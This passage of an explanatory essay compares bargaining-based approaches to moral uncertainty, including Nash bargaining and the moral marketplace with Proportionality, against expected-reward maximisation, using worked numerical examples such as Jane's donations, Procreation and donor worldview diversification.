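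In return, the Kalai–Smorodinsky solution is monotonic, meaning that if new options appear and neither party's maximum changes, neither party ends up worse off. The Nash solution is not monotonic in this sense. If (1, 0.7) is added to the options (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.75, 0.75), the Nash solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to (1, 0.7), and the second party loses 0.05. The Kalai–Smorodinsky solution moves from (0.75, 0.75) to about (0.77, 0.77), and both parties gain.

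The standard version gives every party equal weight, so an uncertain agent would have to include its credences somehow, for example by making the fractions proportional to them. On a straight frontier with a disagreement point of zero, this again divides the turns by credence. But with the third option worth 0.7 under both theories, an agent with 60% credence in the first theory would no longer choose that option outright. It would choose a lottery between that option and the first theory's favourite, with expected scores of about 0.78 under the first theory and 0.52 under the second. The expected reward would fall from 0.70 to about 0.67, whereas the Nash rule gives up no reward in this case.

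### The verdict and what remains open

In the 2019 draft, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt tentatively concluded that the bargaining approach was inferior to at least one version of expected-reward maximisation. They compared it mainly with versions that scale the theories by the spread of their scores, because these, like bargaining, do not require a prior fact about how the theories compare. The coin toss and Jenny's two choices counted against bargaining. They thought its defenders could most plausibly resist the conclusion by appealing to fanaticism. In the abstract of a 2023 working paper, they still called expected-reward maximisation tentatively superior.

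The published version is more balanced. In its abstract, Greaves and Cotton-Barratt call it "an open question" which of the two approaches is better. Kaczmarek and colleagues quote the conclusion that bargaining is "not obviously superior" but not "clearly inferior". The published version still includes the worries about coin tosses and grouping decisions.

For the three-square robot, the case against bargaining is stronger than this verdict suggests. Its two functions already share a scale, so it doesn't need a rule that works without one, and at 60% credence it would give up 0.08 points a turn for a compromise that neither function requires. The comparison is closer for moral theories with no common scale, because maximizing expected value requires stipulating a scale and bargaining requires stipulating a disagreement point. Greaves and Cotton-Barratt leave open which disagreement point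 to use and whether resistance to tiny credences is a merit. They examined only the Nash solution, and Greaves suggests investigating whether other models of bargaining or voting would do better.

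## Giving each goal a share of the resources

When an agent treats its possible goals as bargainers, someone has to specify what each goal gets if they fail to agree. Kaczmarek and colleagues base their answer on markets. In their *moral marketplace theory*, a person who is unsure which moral theory is right imagines a representative for each theory and gives each one a share of her resources equal to her credence in that theory. The representatives own their shares and can spend them on anything the person could. They can also make contracts with one another, but only when both sides would do better than by spending alone. The disagreement point is the outcome when they make no contracts and each spends their own share.

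Plant and Lloyd had each developed similar ideas before their joint paper with Kaczmarek. *Wheeling and dealing* (Plant, 2022) sketched an informal version called internal bargaining. *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, by Lloyd, built a more formal economic model. Lloyd compares moral uncertainty to scarcity. A society that cannot satisfy everyone can give each person a fair share of property and let people trade. If they are rational and well informed, every trade leaves both sides better off. The intuition behind all three works is that someone with 60% credence in a theory should, by default, use 60% of her resources as that theory recommends. Kaczmarek and colleagues call this Proportionality.

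### When the theories have nothing to trade

Their first example is *Torn Up*. Jane is giving away her fortune and is torn between a theory that favours deworming pills for distant children and one that favours local soup kitchens. Suppose she has 60% credence in the deworming theory, which values a dollar spent on deworming five times as much as a dollar spent on soup kitchens. The soup-kitchen theory reverses these values. If she spends d% of her money on deworming and the rest on soup kitchens, her donations score 5d + (100 − d) = 100 + 4d under the deworming theory and d + 5(100 − d) = 500 − 4d under the soup-kitchen theory. Her expected reward is

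0.6(100 + 4d) + 0.4(500 − 4d) = 260 + 0.8d.

This rises with d, so an expected-reward maximiser gives everything to deworming, for an expected reward of 340. In the marketplace, no trade benefits both representatives, because moving a dollar from one charity to the other always helps one representative and hurts the other. Each therefore spends its own share, and Jane's money goes 60% to deworming and 40% to soup kitchens. The expected reward is 308, about 9% less than the maximiser's.

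Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's bargaining rule can also produce this split, but Lloyd shows that the shares no longer match the credences when the theories treat risk differently. Suppose a theory with 60% credence values a share h of the budget at √h, so it favours a certain share over a gamble with the same average, while its rival values the remaining share at 1 − h. If the disagreement point is a credence-weighted lottery for the whole budget, the cautious theory gets only about half the budget, because its representative accepts a smaller share to avoid the risk of getting nothing. In the marketplace, that representative already owns 60% of the budget and doesn't face this risk.

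### Donors who divide their money

Kaczmarek and colleagues point out that real philanthropists already split their giving in roughly this way. Their main example is Open Philanthropy, which advises the billionaire donors Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy described its policy as putting significant resources behind each worldview it found highly plausible, where a worldview is a set of assumptions about what matters and how change happens. The organisation renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025 (Coefficient Giving, 2025) and has kept the policy.

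Coefficient Giving's *Worldview Diversification* lists four worldviews, which centre on global health and wellbeing, global catastrophic risks, scientific and technological progress, and the inclusion of animals. The organisation generally divides money according to how credible it finds each worldview, instead of comparing them on a single scale. It has no precise formula and accepts that it will fail to maximise impact by any one standard.

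Coefficient Giving's practice is looser than Proportionality, and part of the reasoning for it has nothing to do with moral uncertainty. Each worldview offers a limited number of excellent opportunities, so a large funder that wanted only to maximise expected value might also spread its money. Coefficient Giving's *2025 Letter from the CEO* (2026) reports that it directed over $1 billion in 2025, and that it has historically tried to equalise the return on the last dollar within cause areas and sometimes across them. An expected-reward maximiser facing diminishing returns would do the same. Coefficient Giving also thinks it can make sense for smaller donors to focus on one area, whereas under the marketplace Jane would split her money however little she had. Its practice is therefore fairly weak evidence for Proportionality.

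Its worldviews also combine values with forecasts and methods, so they have the same problem as the optimist's and pessimist's packages, where good news gave more weight to unrelated values.

Good Ventures' *Dividing Our Money Between Causes* describes a plan that is closer to the marketplace. Good Ventures, the foundation through which Moskovitz and Tuna give, planned to divide its money into buckets and imagine each one as a person with different values. It compares this to friends who buy lottery tickets and agree beforehand to share any winnings. The agreement doesn't change how much money each friend can expect to win, so they gain from it only if a second million is worth less to them than the first.

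### When both sides gain from a contract

In *Procreation*, Jane is equally torn between total utilitarianism, which favours creating more happy people, and anti-natalism, which holds that creating people is wrong even if they will be happy. She can fund a fertility project, a contraception project or bed nets against malaria. If f, c and m are the shares of her money that go to each, the scores are

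total utilitarianism: 10f − 10c + 3m

anti-natalism: −10f + 10c + 3m.

If each representative spends half the money on their favourite project, the two projects cancel out and both theories score zero. Neither representative would switch to bed nets alone, since that would give up 10 points per unit of money to gain 3. Derek Parfit called this kind of situation an Each-We Dilemma. With a contract, both can put their halves into bed nets and score 3. This is the Nash bargaining solution, so the marketplace recommends it.

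An agent that maximises expected reward does not need the contract. At equal credences, the two rival projects cancel out in the average, which leaves 3m, so Jane should put all her money into bed nets. The same is true at any credence in total utilitarianism between 35% and 65%. At equal credences, the trade only recovers what Jane lost by dividing the money.

The two rules give different answers when one theory is more likely and the shared option is less attractive. Suppose Jane has 60% credence in total utilitarianism and bed nets are worth 1 instead of 3 (these numbers are not from the paper). Without a contract, 60% of the money goes to fertility and 40% to contraception, which scores 2 under total utilitarianism and −2 under anti-natalism.

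An efficient contract cannot fund both rival projects, because moving a little money from each into bed nets would help both sides. The utilitarian representative would reject any contract that funded contraception and not fertility. Let x be the share for fertility, with the rest going to bed nets. The scores are 1 + 9x and 1 − 11x, so the gains over spending alone are 9x − 1 for the utilitarian and 3 − 11x for the anti-natalist. Both sides gain if x is between 1/9 and 3/11, or about 11% and 27%. The Nash solution maximises

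(9x − 1)(3 − 11x) = −99x² + 38x − 3,

which is highest at x = 38/198, or about 19%. The other 81% goes to bed nets.

| Plan | Fertility | Contraception | Bed nets | Utilitarian score | Anti-natalist score | Expected reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Each representative spends alone | 60% | 40% | 0% | 2 | −2 | 0.4 |
| Everything on bed nets | 0% | 0% | 100% | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Marketplace contract | 19% | 0% | 81% | 2.73 | −1.11 | 1.19 |
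| Expected-reward maximiser | 100% | 0% | 0% | 10 | −10 | 2 |

The contract nearly triples the expected reward from spending alone, but it still falls well short of the maximum. Someone who accepts the common scale assumed in the last column gives up 0.81 points by choosing the compromise. A defender of the marketplace can reply that the contract does not need a common scale.

Lloyd's model gives the same 19% with a different bargaining rule, which uses only each side's ranking of the outcomes. The rule considers the efficient outcomes that both sides would accept. For each one, it calculates the fraction of these outcomes that are no better than it for each representative. It then picks the outcome where the smaller of the two fractions is largest, which is the midpoint on a straight frontier like this one. Unlike the Nash solution, Lloyd's rule can include theories that do not rank gambles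 by their expected scores.

Plant suggests that very unequal representatives might not trade at all. If one has £1,000 and the other has £1, the richer one might simply let the poorer one's spending slightly counteract their own. This seems right if the only contract on offer moves all the money to the shared option. But each could instead move £1 to the shared option, which would keep the gap in spending between their rival projects at £999. Both would gain from this contract, however unequal their shares.

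### Small shares and large demands

Plant sees protection against fanaticism as a major advantage of giving each theory a share, as do Kaczmarek and colleagues. In their example, a donor with a tiny credence in a religion hears of a charity that reliably converts people to it, which, according to the religion, saves them from eternal damnation. In the marketplace, the religion's representative controls only a tiny share of the donor's money.

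The same reasoning limits how much morality can demand. Suppose George has saved a few thousand dollars for his dream car when a malaria charity asks him to donate it. He mostly believes that giving the money would be admirable but optional, but he has some sympathy for Peter Singer's view that people in rich countries must give most of their spare money to those in desperate need. Giving is permissible under both views and keeping the money might be gravely wrong, so maximising expected choiceworthiness seems to require him to give it all. In the marketplace, if he has 10% credence in Singer's view, he may give just 10% of the money. He may also give all of it, because the common-sense representative is indifferent.

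A small share can still give a representative a lot of bargaining power. Suppose a donor has 99% credence in a theory that values only human health and 1% in a theory that values only wetlands. Each unit of money spent on vaccines is worth 1 under the health theory. Restoring wetlands next to towns is worth 1 under the wetland theory but −100 under the health theory, because it breeds mosquitoes. Restoring remote wetlands is worth 0.5 under the wetland theory and does no harm.

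If the representatives spend alone, the wetland representative's 1% of the budget does more harm to health than all the vaccines do good. The health representative will therefore give up much of its money for a contract that keeps wetlands away from towns. With the equal-weight Nash solution that Kaczmarek and colleagues use, remote wetlands receive about 51% of the whole budget. If the bargaining weights match the credences, as in Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's version, they receive 3%. In a case like this, the choice between the two versions determines whether the marketplace resists fanaticism, although Kaczmarek and colleagues call it unimportant for their purposes.

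### Paying for moral advice

An uncertain agent can often do better by learning which goal is right, but Plant doubts that internal bargaining can account for this. If a donor expects that studying philosophy will change her credences, one representative stands to gain money from her studies and the other stands to lose it.

Lloyd answers that each representative is certain of their own theory. In Lloyd's example, a donor has 100 units of money, an infallible oracle and a choice like the one in *Procreation*, except that the shared option is worth 9 a unit. Without the oracle, both representatives agree to the shared option and each scores 900. With the oracle, each expects to receive the whole budget and score 1,000, minus the oracle's fee. Both therefore agree to pay any fee below 100 points, which is also the most an expected-reward maximiser would pay. But they agree for incompatible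 reasons, like Alice and Bob with their bet on the cake, and one of them will lose everything.

The marketplace also fails to match expected-reward maximisation when the advice is unreliable. Suppose Jane has equal credences in *Torn Up* and can consult an adviser who is right 60% of the time. If she maximises expected reward, following the advice raises it from 300 to 340, so the advice is worth up to 40 points to her. In the marketplace, the advice only moves the split from 50–50 to 60–40 in favour of the theory the adviser backs. A representative who is sure of their own theory expects a 52% share on average, which raises their expected score from 300 to 308, so the representatives would give up at most 8 points for the advice.

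### Is moral uncertainty like uncertainty about facts?

Defenders of maximising expected choiceworthiness often argue by analogy that, since expected utility theory is the standard way to handle uncertainty about facts, a similar rule should handle uncertainty about morality. The philosopher Christian Tarsney writes that treating the two differently without being forced to is at least "inelegant and undermotivated". Kaczmarek and colleagues raise three objections to the analogy but do not claim that they are fatal.

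A gambler can measure every outcome in dollars, but moral theories may share no common scale. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord reply that some theories are easy to compare. Two forms of utilitarianism might differ only in whether animals count, and then saving a human life seems equally important under both. Lloyd answers that human lives could just as well matter more under the humans-only version, since nothing else matters there. The comparison is therefore open to dispute, but few people who come to care about animals would say they now care less about humans. Where theories have no common scale, a maximiser can still stipulate one by normalising them.

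Kaczmarek and colleagues also find looking for the best compromise between theories more attractive than looking for the best gamble. MacAskill has similarly compared moral uncertainty to a group of people who want different things. But one cannot be unfair to a theory as one can to a person. If Jane wants to do what is actually right, she has reason to compromise only when compromising makes her more likely to do what is right or makes her mistakes less serious.

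Their remaining objection is that the analogy conflicts with Proportionality. This will persuade only people who already trust Proportionality, and Lloyd mentions a reason for doubt. Investors often divide their savings equally among the funds they are offered, so many put four fifths of their money into bonds when offered four bond funds and one stock fund, and four fifths into stocks when the numbers are reversed. The same habit could explain why splitting donations feels right. Lloyd replies that his intuition about moral uncertainty survives reflection much better than any intuition he has about splitting under factual uncertainty.

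Lloyd adds that good and bad luck tend to even out over repeated bets on dice, whereas a moral theory that is wrong about one choice will be wrong about every choice of the same kind. That is true, but many factual questions are like this too. For example, if insects are not sentient, every donation to help them fails for the same reason.

Plant's objection rests on a pair of cases. In one, a person can save one life for certain or take a one-in-a-million chance of saving a billion lives. In the other, she can save one life or convert someone to a religion that she thinks has a one-in-a-million chance of being true, and that values a conversion as much as a billion lives. The long shot has an expected value of 1,000 lives in both cases, but Plant thinks it is a mistake only in the second, where the conversion will very probably be worth nothing. However, an act can also be very probably worth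 nothing because of uncertainty about a fact rather than about morality. For example, a rescuer might save a billion tiny organisms that have a one-in-a-million chance of being conscious.

Lloyd's last argument is that treating moral uncertainty like factual uncertainty leads to an infinite regress. Moral theories disagree about how much risk to take, so anyone who treats the two alike must also be unsure how much moral risk to take, then how to handle that uncertainty, and so on. Rejecting the analogy stops this regress. But as Plant concedes, a person can still be unsure whether internal bargaining is the right method, and the bargaining model does not tell her what to do about that.

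### Choices that cannot be split

Proportionality doesn't determine what to do when there is nothing to divide. In an example from Kaczmarek and colleagues, a runaway trolley will kill two strangers unless a bystander pushes a man in front of it, which would kill him. The bystander has 10% credence in a theory that requires pushing the man and 90% in one that forbids it.

One proposed solution is to give each representative a lottery ticket with a chance of winning equal to the credence in their theory. The winner decides, but the representatives can make contracts before the draw. This works well when they can agree on a third option. For example, suppose a flooding mine has 10 giraffes in one shaft and 20 canaries in another. Blocking either shaft saves the animals inside and drowns the others, while blocking neither saves six giraffes and twelve canaries. One theory counts all the animals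 equally, and the other counts a canary as a quarter of a giraffe. At equal credences, leaving both shafts open scores 18 and 9 under the two theories, compared with expected scores of 15 and 7.5 for the lottery, so both representatives agree to it.

In the trolley case the representatives have nothing to agree on, so the lottery leaves a 10% chance that the bystander will push George. One of the three authors finds this plausible and another finds it "wildly unattractive". The authors' alternative is to choose the option most likely to win once the representatives have made their contracts, which means not pushing George. They argue that such a theory is meant to recommend a definite action, but they leave open which solution is better.

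The alternative gives the right answer about George, but when no contract is possible it ignores the stakes, as it did in the choice about eating meat. It also fits badly with Proportionality. Suppose a foundation has 60% credence in the deworming theory and ten equal grants that it cannot divide. If it gives each grant separately to the theory with the highest chance, deworming gets all ten. Lloyd prefers a separate lottery for each grant, which gives deworming six on average and approaches an exact 60–40 split as the grants become smaller and more numerous. The foundation could also treat the ten grants as one resource and split them six to four, but its spending would then depend on whether it considered the grants together.

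### Contracts that cover several decisions

Plant brings the stakes back in by letting the representatives trade across decisions. Someone with 40% credence that eating factory-farmed meat is seriously wrong, and 60% that it is permissible, could order a salad now and do more charity work later in return. A student torn between AI safety and global poverty would probably achieve little by dividing her career 60–40, so her representatives might agree that she should specialise in one field and give most of her donations to the other.

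These trades require the representatives to consider several decisions at once. Kaczmarek and colleagues answer Greaves and Cotton-Barratt's worry about grouping decisions arbitrarily with a principle they call *decisionism*, under which a person's options are the plans she can decide on now. The bargain therefore covers both of Jenny's choices, since she can decide on them together, but it does not have to cover a complete plan for the rest of her life, which nobody can decide on now.

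This handles Jenny's case, but it makes the right action depend on how far ahead a person can plan. In Lloyd's example, a donor with equal credence in two theories receives 100 units of money now and 100 later. She can spend the present money on D or E and the later money on E or F. One theory values D, E and F at 10, 2 and 1 per unit, and the other values them at 1, 2 and 10. If she can plan for both periods, the representatives agree to spend everything on D now and everything on F later, which scores 1,100 under each theory. If she can decide on only one period at a time, they split the money evenly in each period, which scores 750 under each theory. An expected-reward maximiser who puts the theories on one fixed scale scores 1,100 either way.

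Decisionism helps even less when the later choice is a surprise. Lloyd lets the representatives make contracts about choices that may never arise. In one example, a donor has 100 units to spend now and a 20% chance of receiving another 100 later. One representative gives up all their present spending to control about 75 of the later units instead of 50. But Lloyd holds that if the money arrives, the donor should recalculate the contract as if she had always known it would, so that her old evidence does not bind her. The representative then controls only about 55 units.

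The representative initially valued the original contract at 36 points and spending alone at zero. A contract for 55 units would have been worth about −33, so a representative who knew about the recalculation would have refused it. In Lloyd's model, they accept because they falsely believe that the donor will honour future contracts in full.
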